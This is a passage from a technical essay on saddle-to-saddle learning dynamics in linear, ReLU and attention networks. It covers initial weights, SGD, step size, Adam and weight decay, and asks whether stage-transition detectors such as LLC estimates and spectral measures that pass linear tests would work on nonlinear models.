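Each mode has two weight vectors with one entry per hidden unit. One gives how strongly the mode's input direction drives each hidden unit, and the other gives how strongly each hidden unit drives the mode's output direction. While the weights are small, the average of the two vectors grows exponentially at rate s, and their difference shrinks at the same rate. The squared length of the initial average therefore replaces w₀. For weaker modes, only the part of the average perpendicular to the stronger modes' vectors counts, because the stronger modes suppress the rest.

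With three hidden units, this leaves the weakest mode with a single random number. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, that mode's half-rise time lies between about 4.3 and 7.7 in 90% of runs, compared with 4.61 for the aligned start. With 100 hidden units and weights scaled to give the same average w₀, this 90% range is only about 0.25 time units wide. This fits the experiments of Jacot and colleagues, in which runs from different seeds became more alike as the width grew. A tester using a narrow network should calculate the predicted time separately for each run.

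The imbalance hardly matters if the weights start small enough. Corlouer and colleagues tracked it, as the difference between neighbouring layers' Gram matrices, while training networks with two and four layers from random weights. It barely changed in absolute terms, but became small relative to the weights as they grew.

Alignment improves in a stronger sense, since the singular directions turn towards the target's. Martin and colleagues checked this in the limiting case where the singular values fill a continuous range. They simulated networks with 500 inputs at several initial scales ρ and averaged ten runs for each. The alignment errors followed the same curve in ordinary time for every small ρ, while the loss stayed near its initial value. The loss curves approached a common limit when plotted against time divided by ln(1/ρ).

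That limit has an initial plateau but no later ones. If the singular values are spread evenly between 1 and 4, the loss starts to fall at a rescaled time of 1/8. It reaches 23% of its initial value at 0.2, 11% at 0.25 and zero at 1/2. The drop is steepest at its start, so a detector based on the loss slope would correctly report one boundary in the loss curve, even though the run learns hundreds of modes.

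These results depend on a random start in which one layer is zero. For networks in which every layer starts random, Corlouer and colleagues cite Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), who describe how the generalisation error changes during training when depth, width and the amount of data all grow in fixed proportion. Their work gives a predicted error curve to compare with a real run, rather than a list of times for individual modes.

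### Noise and large steps

SGD doesn't seem to change the order in which a linear network learns its modes. The six-layer network that Corlouer and colleagues trained learned its five modes in the same order with SGD as with full gradients, but took longer with SGD.

The pace is harder to predict. In another experiment, SGD took about 200 time units to learn all three modes, while a simulation of the continuous noise model took about 30. Noise alone can't explain the gap, because the continuous model includes noise of the same strength. The initial weights could also have a large effect. In a four-layer network, the wait is inversely proportional to the square of each layer's initial weight, so weights 2.6 times smaller would lengthen it from 30 time units to 200. Measuring SGD's effect on the pace fairly would require starting both runs from the same weights and repeating the comparison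 over many seeds. Until someone does this, a test of detectors on SGD runs should take its reference times from the measured mode strengths in each run.

The size of the steps also changes the times. Near the saddle, a step of size η multiplies each small weight by 1 + ηs, whereas gradient flow would multiply it by e^(ηs) over the same interval. This lengthens the wait by a factor of

ηs / ln(1 + ηs).

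For the strongest mode in the example, the delay is 0.2% at a step size of 0.001 and 19% at 0.1. The order stays the same at both step sizes.

Above a certain step size, the network can't settle at the minimum. Gradient descent is stable only if η is below 2 divided by the *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss surface. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, showed that the sharpness at a balanced minimum with L layers is

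L · s₁^(2 − 2/L),

where s₁ is the largest singular value. In the example this is 8, so the limit is 0.25. A four-layer network with the same target has a sharpness of 32 and a limit of 0.0625.

Training can still proceed in stages beyond the limit. Ghosh and colleagues trained a three-layer network whose loss first dropped from saddle to saddle and then oscillated. After training left the first saddle, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value. They proved that, in the range they analysed, only the strongest modes oscillate, and the step size determines how many. At still larger step sizes, the oscillation becomes more complicated and eventually chaotic.

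This could confuse a detector. In the example, at a step size of 0.3, the strongest mode alternates between strengths of 2.14 and 5.19 instead of settling at 4. Its share of the loss changes by about 1 at every step, between 1.73 and 0.71. Learning the weakest mode lowers the loss by only 0.5, so the raw loss curve hides that drop. Averaging the loss over pairs of steps would reveal it. Measuring the sharpness wouldn't, because the strongest mode determines the sharpness before and after the drop.

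Large steps make the assumption of balanced layers more accurate. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance between layers, but Ghosh and colleagues proved that the imbalance shrinks towards zero when gradient descent oscillates beyond the limit, provided the initial weights are small enough. Just below the limit, the imbalance shrinks only until the oscillation dies out.

### When do two modes merge into one drop?

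Modes with close singular values can produce a single drop in the loss, as the earlier pair of 1.1 and 1 did. In a two-layer network, each rise lasts about 2.2/s and is centred on the half-rise time, so two rises stop overlapping when the gap between their half-rise times exceeds half the sum of their lengths. For singular values s₁ and s₂ this means roughly

ln(1/w₀) > 2.2 · (s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ − s₂),

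as long as both values are near 1.

Two drops can be visible before the rises are fully separate. The next table sets the weaker singular value to 1 and gives the smallest stronger value that meets each standard.

| w₀ | Loss slope has two peaks | Rises no longer overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.12 | 1.18 |

With w₀ = 10⁻⁴, modes of 1.4 and 1 therefore produce one drop in the loss. A single boundary is the correct output there for a detector based on the loss curve, but a detector that tracks the singular values of the product matrix could still separate the two modes.

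Rises are much less likely to merge in deeper networks. If every layer starts at 0.01 times the identity, the half-rise time is about 100/s for three layers and 5,000/s for four, while each rise still takes only about 2/s. A 2% difference between singular values is then enough to separate their rises with three layers, and 0.04% is enough with four. These thresholds hold only if the modes start at the same strength. With random initial weights, a mode that starts larger can rise before one with a slightly higher singular value.

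### Correlated inputs and Adam

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, but the directions in which they vary independently match the target's modes, the modes still evolve separately. A mode whose input direction has variance v then follows

dw/dt = 2vw(s − w),

and its half-rise time is ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2sv). The product sv takes over the role of the singular value in the growth rate. A mode with s = 4 and v = 0.25 reaches half strength at time 5.30, long after a mode with s = 2 and v = 1, which gets there at 2.48. Both clear stages and a formula survive, but the order of the singular values alone no longer gives the order of learning.

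When the directions don't match, the modes interact. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied this in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* for networks that have finished training with weight decay. With one hidden layer and weight decay just weak enough for the network to learn anything, its singular directions match those of the input-output correlation matrix, the average product of outputs and inputs. As the weight decay goes to zero, the network's directions rotate towards those of the best linear solution.

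The early part of a training run should resemble the first case. When all the weights are tiny, their gradients depend only on the input-output correlation matrix, and the largest singular value of that matrix determines how fast the network learns the first mode. After that the directions can rotate, so separate S-shaped curves no longer describe the later modes.

Correlations also arise by chance, because a finite sample from a white distribution isn't exactly white. Different training sets therefore give slightly different transition points. Ladewig and colleagues averaged the learned singular values over at least a thousand random training sets of a given size, and the sharp transitions became smeared. A tester can avoid this by whitening the actual training set or by drawing fresh examples at every step.

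Adam breaks the formula in a different way. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its steps don't shrink with the gradients near a saddle. In the simplest version, with no averaging over past steps, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η per step. If the target and the initial layers are diagonal, all the modes then grow together as (0.01 + ηk)² after k steps, and each one stops when it reaches its own singular value. The long plateaus disappear, and the weakest mode reaches half strength first. With η = 0.001, the modes with s = 1, 2 and 4 reach half strength after about 700, 990 and 1,400 steps.

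Real Adam averages over past steps, which changes these numbers. It also treats each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on how the target's modes line up with individual weights. Experiments that test a detector against the exact times should use plain gradient descent.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds β times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For one balanced mode in a two-layer network, this gives (s − w)² + 2βw, which is lowest at

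w = s − β

if β is below s, and at zero otherwise. As β rises, the mode shrinks continuously and vanishes at β = s.

With the time scale used so far, weight decay changes the growth equation to dw/dt = 2w(s − β − w), so s − β replaces s everywhere in the learning-time formula. With β = 0.5, the half-rise times in the example increase from 1.32, 2.48 and 4.61 to 1.49, 3.21 and 8.52. With β = 1.2, the network never learns the weakest mode, so a detector that reports only two boundaries is correct. Weight decay also helps satisfy the assumption that the layers are balanced, because it makes any imbalance between them decay exponentially, as Ladewig and colleagues note.

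In deeper networks, even a little weight decay can change the outcome. Ladewig and colleagues showed that with three or more layers, the absence of a mode is always a local minimum of that mode's share of the loss. The saddles where an ordinary run would pause can therefore become places where it stops for good. If every layer starts at a₀, a mode can grow only if

s · a₀^(L−2) > β.

For three layers and a₀ = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.005 delays learning of the weakest mode in the example from about time 99 to about time 138, and a weight decay of 0.01 prevents the network from learning it. The fully trained network could keep this mode at a much higher weight decay, but training from small weights can't reach that state without noise.

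Because of this, a deeper network has two thresholds for each mode. At the *loss crossing*, the states with and without the mode have equal loss. At the higher *limit of stability*, the state with the mode disappears, and the mode's strength jumps to zero. For three layers and white inputs, the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues give 0.397 · s^(4/3) for the crossing and 0.472 · s^(4/3) for the limit. Just below the limit, the mode still has a quarter of its full strength.

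The next table compares both formulas with the thresholds that *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* reports for the three-layer network described earlier.

| Singular value | Measured threshold | Limit of stability | Loss crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.351 | 0.295 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.411 | 0.345 |

The measured values are 2% to 3% above the limits of stability and about 22% above the loss crossings, so they are almost certainly limits of stability. This makes sense if the experimenters started from a fully trained network and slowly raised β, because the network would then keep each mode until the state with that mode disappeared. One appendix describes raising β, but another describes lowering it. A network that starts without a mode would need noise to learn it, and should do so only at β below the limit of stability.

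The distinction matters for the paper's main experiments, which use β = 0.32. The paper describes the state with both modes as the global minimum at this value, but 0.32 is above the loss crossing for the weaker mode, so the state with only the stronger mode should have the lower loss. The caption of the corresponding plot gives β = 0.03, where the description would be correct.

In those experiments, networks with ordinary random weights learned both modes in about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. Networks that started with only the stronger mode took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other one, and those that started with neither took more than 10,000 to learn both. The loss stayed flat during the wait and then dropped abruptly.

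Although this looks like a saddle plateau, the network is in a local minimum and leaves when SGD noise happens to push it over a barrier. The logarithm of the average waiting time rose almost linearly with the batch size divided by the step size, as the theory of such escapes predicts. The experiments varied only the step size, with 50 runs at each of five values.

The theory predicts the waiting time much less accurately. The measurements imply an effective barrier of 0.15, while the paper calculates 0.003 for the easiest path, although its own equations give about 0.028. The paper attributes the gap between the measured and calculated barriers to the many other directions in which the weights can move. Because the escape is random, the boundary time varies between runs, and a tester has to determine it from the mode strengths in each run.

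## Does a detector that passes these tests work on nonlinear networks?

Every correction in the previous section kept the network linear. Language models are nonlinear, so a detector's good score on the solved models is useful for monitoring them only if nonlinear networks move between stages in a similar way.

The best reason to expect such a detector to work on nonlinear networks is a theory first posted in December 2025. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, argue that one mechanism produces staged learning in many kinds of network. They cover linear, ReLU and convolutional networks, quadratic networks (where each hidden unit's response is quadratic in its input weights), and linear self-attention, which is a transformer's attention without the softmax step. A *unit* here is a hidden neuron, a convolutional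 kernel or an attention head. In their theory, each transition between stages brings one or a few more units into effective use. This raises the rank of a linear network and adds a kink to the function a ReLU network computes.

### How a run gets from one saddle to the next

A narrow network's critical points reappear in every wider network of the same kind. For example, if a network with one hidden neuron has been trained to a minimum of its loss, we can replace the neuron with two copies that have the same input weights and split the output weight between them, say 30% and 70%. The wider network computes the same function, and the slope of its loss with respect to every weight is still zero. Adding a neuron whose weights are all zero usually produces a critical point too. The narrow network's minimum typically becomes a saddle in the wider one, because changing the extra neuron's weights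 can lower the loss, but it can also become a local minimum.

The saddles are connected by *invariant manifolds*, sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In a ReLU network, neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, and in a linear network, weights of rank k stay at rank k or below. On such a set, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. If a small nudge at a saddle breaks only one of these constraints, training continues as if the network had one more unit, until it reaches a critical point of that wider network.

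Random initial weights don't lie exactly on any of these sets. A run stays close to them only if some weights grow much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

In a linear network, weights grow faster along some *directions* than others. Suppose all the weights start near 0.01 and the two largest singular values are 4 and 2. By the time the weights along the first direction have grown 100-fold, to 1, those along the second have grown only 10-fold, to 0.1. The growth involves every hidden unit, so the weight matrix has sizeable entries throughout but is close to rank 1.

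In linear self-attention, one head becomes active while the others stay near zero. While the weights are small, they roughly follow dv/dt = v², so larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.038. Under exponential growth, the second would have reached 0.8 by the time the first reached 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove both results for simplified equations that hold while the weights are small. They rely on heuristic arguments and simulations for the rest of the run.

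### What the theory predicts about plateaus

In the linear case, the data cause the transitions by determining the singular values, whereas in the self-attention case the transitions come from differences between the initial weights. The two kinds of transition therefore respond differently to changes in the experiment.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | little effect, if there were already enough | shorter plateaus |
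| Singular values closer together | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| All singular values equal | only the first plateau remains | later plateaus remain |
| Weights at a plateau | low rank, spread over all units | a few large units, the rest near zero |

Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the random initial values then lie closer together. Simulations with three modes matched these predictions.

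If a run starts far from any saddle, with initial weights that are large but nearly low-rank, the loss should fall quickly before its first plateau. Simulated linear networks did this, so a run with no initial plateau can still have later ones.

The theory has limits that matter for language models. Its fixed points and invariant manifolds exist in deep networks and in softmax attention, but its analysis of the dynamics covers only two layers. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each layer follows the linear or the quadratic pattern according to how its output depends on its own weights. Networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. From small weights they develop rank-1 weights, as linear networks do, but rank-1 weights aren't an invariant manifold for tanh, so training has no such manifold to follow to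 the next saddle.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* likewise describes staging in nonlinear and attention models as less exact, but it credits Kunin and colleagues (2025) with predicting the order, timing and size of successive activations in two-layer networks that start from small weights. Detectors could be tested on nonlinear networks by comparing the times they report with those predictions.

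### A ReLU network with exact learning times

A detector may fail on a nonlinear network even where the mechanism carries over. A ReLU network small enough to solve by hand shows why. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The target is 3x for positive x and −x for negative x, and the inputs are symmetric around zero with variance 1.

Let the first neuron start with an input weight of 0.01 and the second with −0.01, and let both output weights start at 0.01. The first neuron then responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones, so they never interfere. If p and q are the slopes the network has learned on the two sides, gradient flow gives

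dp/dt = p(3 − p) and dq/dt = q(1 − q).

These are the same S-shaped curves as in a linear network. The half-rise times are 3.44 and 9.21, and the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.

A detector based on the slope of the loss works as well here as before. It reports both boundaries too early, each by 0.16 of the length of the rise.

A detector that tracks the rank of the product matrix misses the second boundary. The product of the two weight matrices is the single number p − q, which rises to nearly 3 and then falls to 2. Its numerical rank goes from 0 to 1 during the first rise and then stays at 1.

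A perfect LLC measurement instead misses the first boundary, because λ is 1/2 on both sides of it. As in the linear case, the target here is the function learned so far. While the second neuron's weights are near zero, a tiny change can make it respond to positive inputs, as the first neuron does. In that region, only one combination of the weights affects the loss, so λ is 1/2. The same is true at the start of training, when both neurons are near zero. Once the second neuron has learned its slope, both slopes affect the loss and λ is 1.

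### What happened when researchers tried transformers?

Hitchcock and Hoogland extended their comparison of samplers to a small language model, an attention-only transformer with four layers of eight heads each. They trained it on text for 75,000 steps and estimated the LLC of individual heads at checkpoints, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, the best-supported sampler for large linear networks, gave more consistent curves than plain SGLD and had fewer spikes in its loss records. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler returned no number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible one without warning.

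This is encouraging, because a ranking of samplers from linear networks held up on a nonlinear one. But the published curves come from a single head whose true LLC is unknown. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, as the tightly held chains on linear networks showed. The experiment also didn't check whether the curves changed at the right times.

Shirodkar and Narayanan compared LLC estimates with their spectral measures on a one-block transformer trained on modular addition. They used four widths with 30 random seeds each, and 101 of the 120 runs learned to answer new examples.

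| Width | LLC estimate | Smallest gradient eigenvalue | Sum of the log eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 821 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | −394 |
| 64 | 517 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | −1,090 |
| 128 | 666 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | −3,260 |
| 256 | 627 | 5.0 × 10⁻²⁴ | −7,520 |

The spectral measures fell steadily with width, while the LLC estimates had almost no relation to it. Sampling for about nine times as long at width 128 barely reduced the spread between seeds, from 80 to 76, so short chains don't explain the result.

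It is less clear that the LLC estimates failed. In linear networks the true λ stops changing once the hidden layers are wide enough, and the same could be true here. The pull was also 1,000 at the two smaller widths and 300 at the two larger ones, and this difference could have hidden a real trend.

The spectral measures had an advantage too, because a wider model has more eigenvalues to add up. The sum grows 19-fold from the narrowest model to the widest, but the average per dimension only goes from about −12 to −29. The sweep also compares finished models of different sizes, while a stage detector has to compare one model at different points in training.

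Shirodkar and Narayanan made that second comparison on two tasks that show grokking, modular addition and sparse parity. In sparse parity, a ReLU network receives 30 inputs of +1 or −1 and has to output the product of three of them. The table shows the typical factor by which each signal changed before, during and after the jump in accuracy on new examples.

| Signal | Addition | Parity |
|---|---|---|
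| LLC estimate | 4.0, 1.02, 1.05 | 3.6, 1.04, 1.10 |
| Smallest singular value of the activations | 43, 2.1, 15 | 1.9, 20, 6,400 |
| Mean squared gradient along the matching direction | 5.6, 220, 80 | 520, 30, 870,000 |

The signals changed most at different times. The LLC estimate changed most before the jump on both tasks. The gradient signal changed most during the jump on addition, but long after it on parity. Any of these timings could be right, because the general solution to modular addition is known to grow before accuracy jumps, and on parity the weights kept approaching a degenerate minimum well after the jump. The LLC settings for parity had also failed the paper's quality check. Without a known answer, the table can't show which signal is the best detector.

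The theory behind the spectral measures makes the more precise prediction that, as training on parity approaches a degenerate minimum, the gradient signal should shrink as the square of the smallest singular value. With SGD and squared error, the exponent averaged 2.06 in four of five runs and was 0.36 in the fifth. With more training data, the approach to the minimum took 350 steps or fewer, which was too fast to measure an exponent even with checkpoints every 50 steps.

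The prediction fails for the addition transformer, which was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between the output scores, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the loss, and the slopes with respect to the scores add up to zero. Adam's updates don't generally add up to zero, because it uses a separate step size for each parameter. If three output biases have slopes of 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, Adam may move all three by nearly the same distance, the first down and the other two up. The weights then drift in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, while the theory assumes they move directly toward the minimum.

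The gradient eigenvalue and the singular value still tended to rise and fall together in the transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the rate law did not hold.

### What the linear tests leave out

A linear network passes its saddles in order of rank, as Martin and colleagues proved for two layers. The ReLU example has no such order, and the pentagon in the toy model of superposition isn't a saddle.

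Nonlinear networks also have more ways for weights not to matter. Hitchcock and Hoogland list several:

- If a ReLU never switches on, its output weights can take any value, and its input weights can change freely until it does switch on.
- If two neurons share the same input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters.
- Normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs, make some changes of scale invisible.

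A ReLU that is always on behaves linearly, so parts of a nonlinear network may well have the degeneracy of a linear one. Other parts won't, and even on linear networks a sampler's accuracy depended on the kind of minimum. Shirodkar and Narayanan tuned a sampler to the exact λ of their small linear networks, but nobody can do this for a language model because its exact λ is unknown.

Some transitions in nonlinear networks do not occur in a test with unlimited, noise-free data. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) follows a very small network trained on 100 examples for up to two million steps. The network first pauses on a plateau, then moves to nearly optimal weights, and finally drifts to a solution that overfits. With noisy examples, the training error stays flat near the optimum, so the training loss alone would give a detector little sign that the drift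 toward overfitting is beginning.

### How much does a pass or a fail count?

A linear network is about the easiest test a detector will get, because the tester can make the transitions as sharp as necessary. A detector that misses these transitions is unlikely to find messier ones in a language model. But a detector can pass for reasons that don't apply to nonlinear networks, as the rank detector does.

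Failing a linear test is probably stronger evidence about whether a detector works on language models than passing one. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose that 95% of the detectors that work on language models would pass, and that 40% of those that don't work would pass too. A fail would then divide the odds that a detector works by 12, while a pass would multiply them by about 2.4.

A failure counts this strongly only if the solved model contains the change that the detector is meant to find. A detector that counts active units would fail on a linear network, where all units become active during the first rise, but it could still work on self-attention, where heads switch on one at a time. Even a perfect LLC measurement misses the last boundary in some linear networks, because λ stays the same there. That result counts against using the LLC to find every stage, but not against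 the sampler.

Passing these tests is stronger evidence that a detector will work on a nonlinear network if the same mechanism operates there, which experimenters can check in small models. They can inspect the weights during a plateau to see whether they are low-rank, sparse or neither, and they can retrain with different settings. Smaller initial weights should lengthen a plateau near a saddle. Adding heads should shorten it if differences between the initial weights cause the transitions, but not if the data cause them. If the waiting time grows exponentially as the gradient noise shrinks, the network is probably escaping from a local minimum, and success on saddles is weak evidence that a detector will work there.
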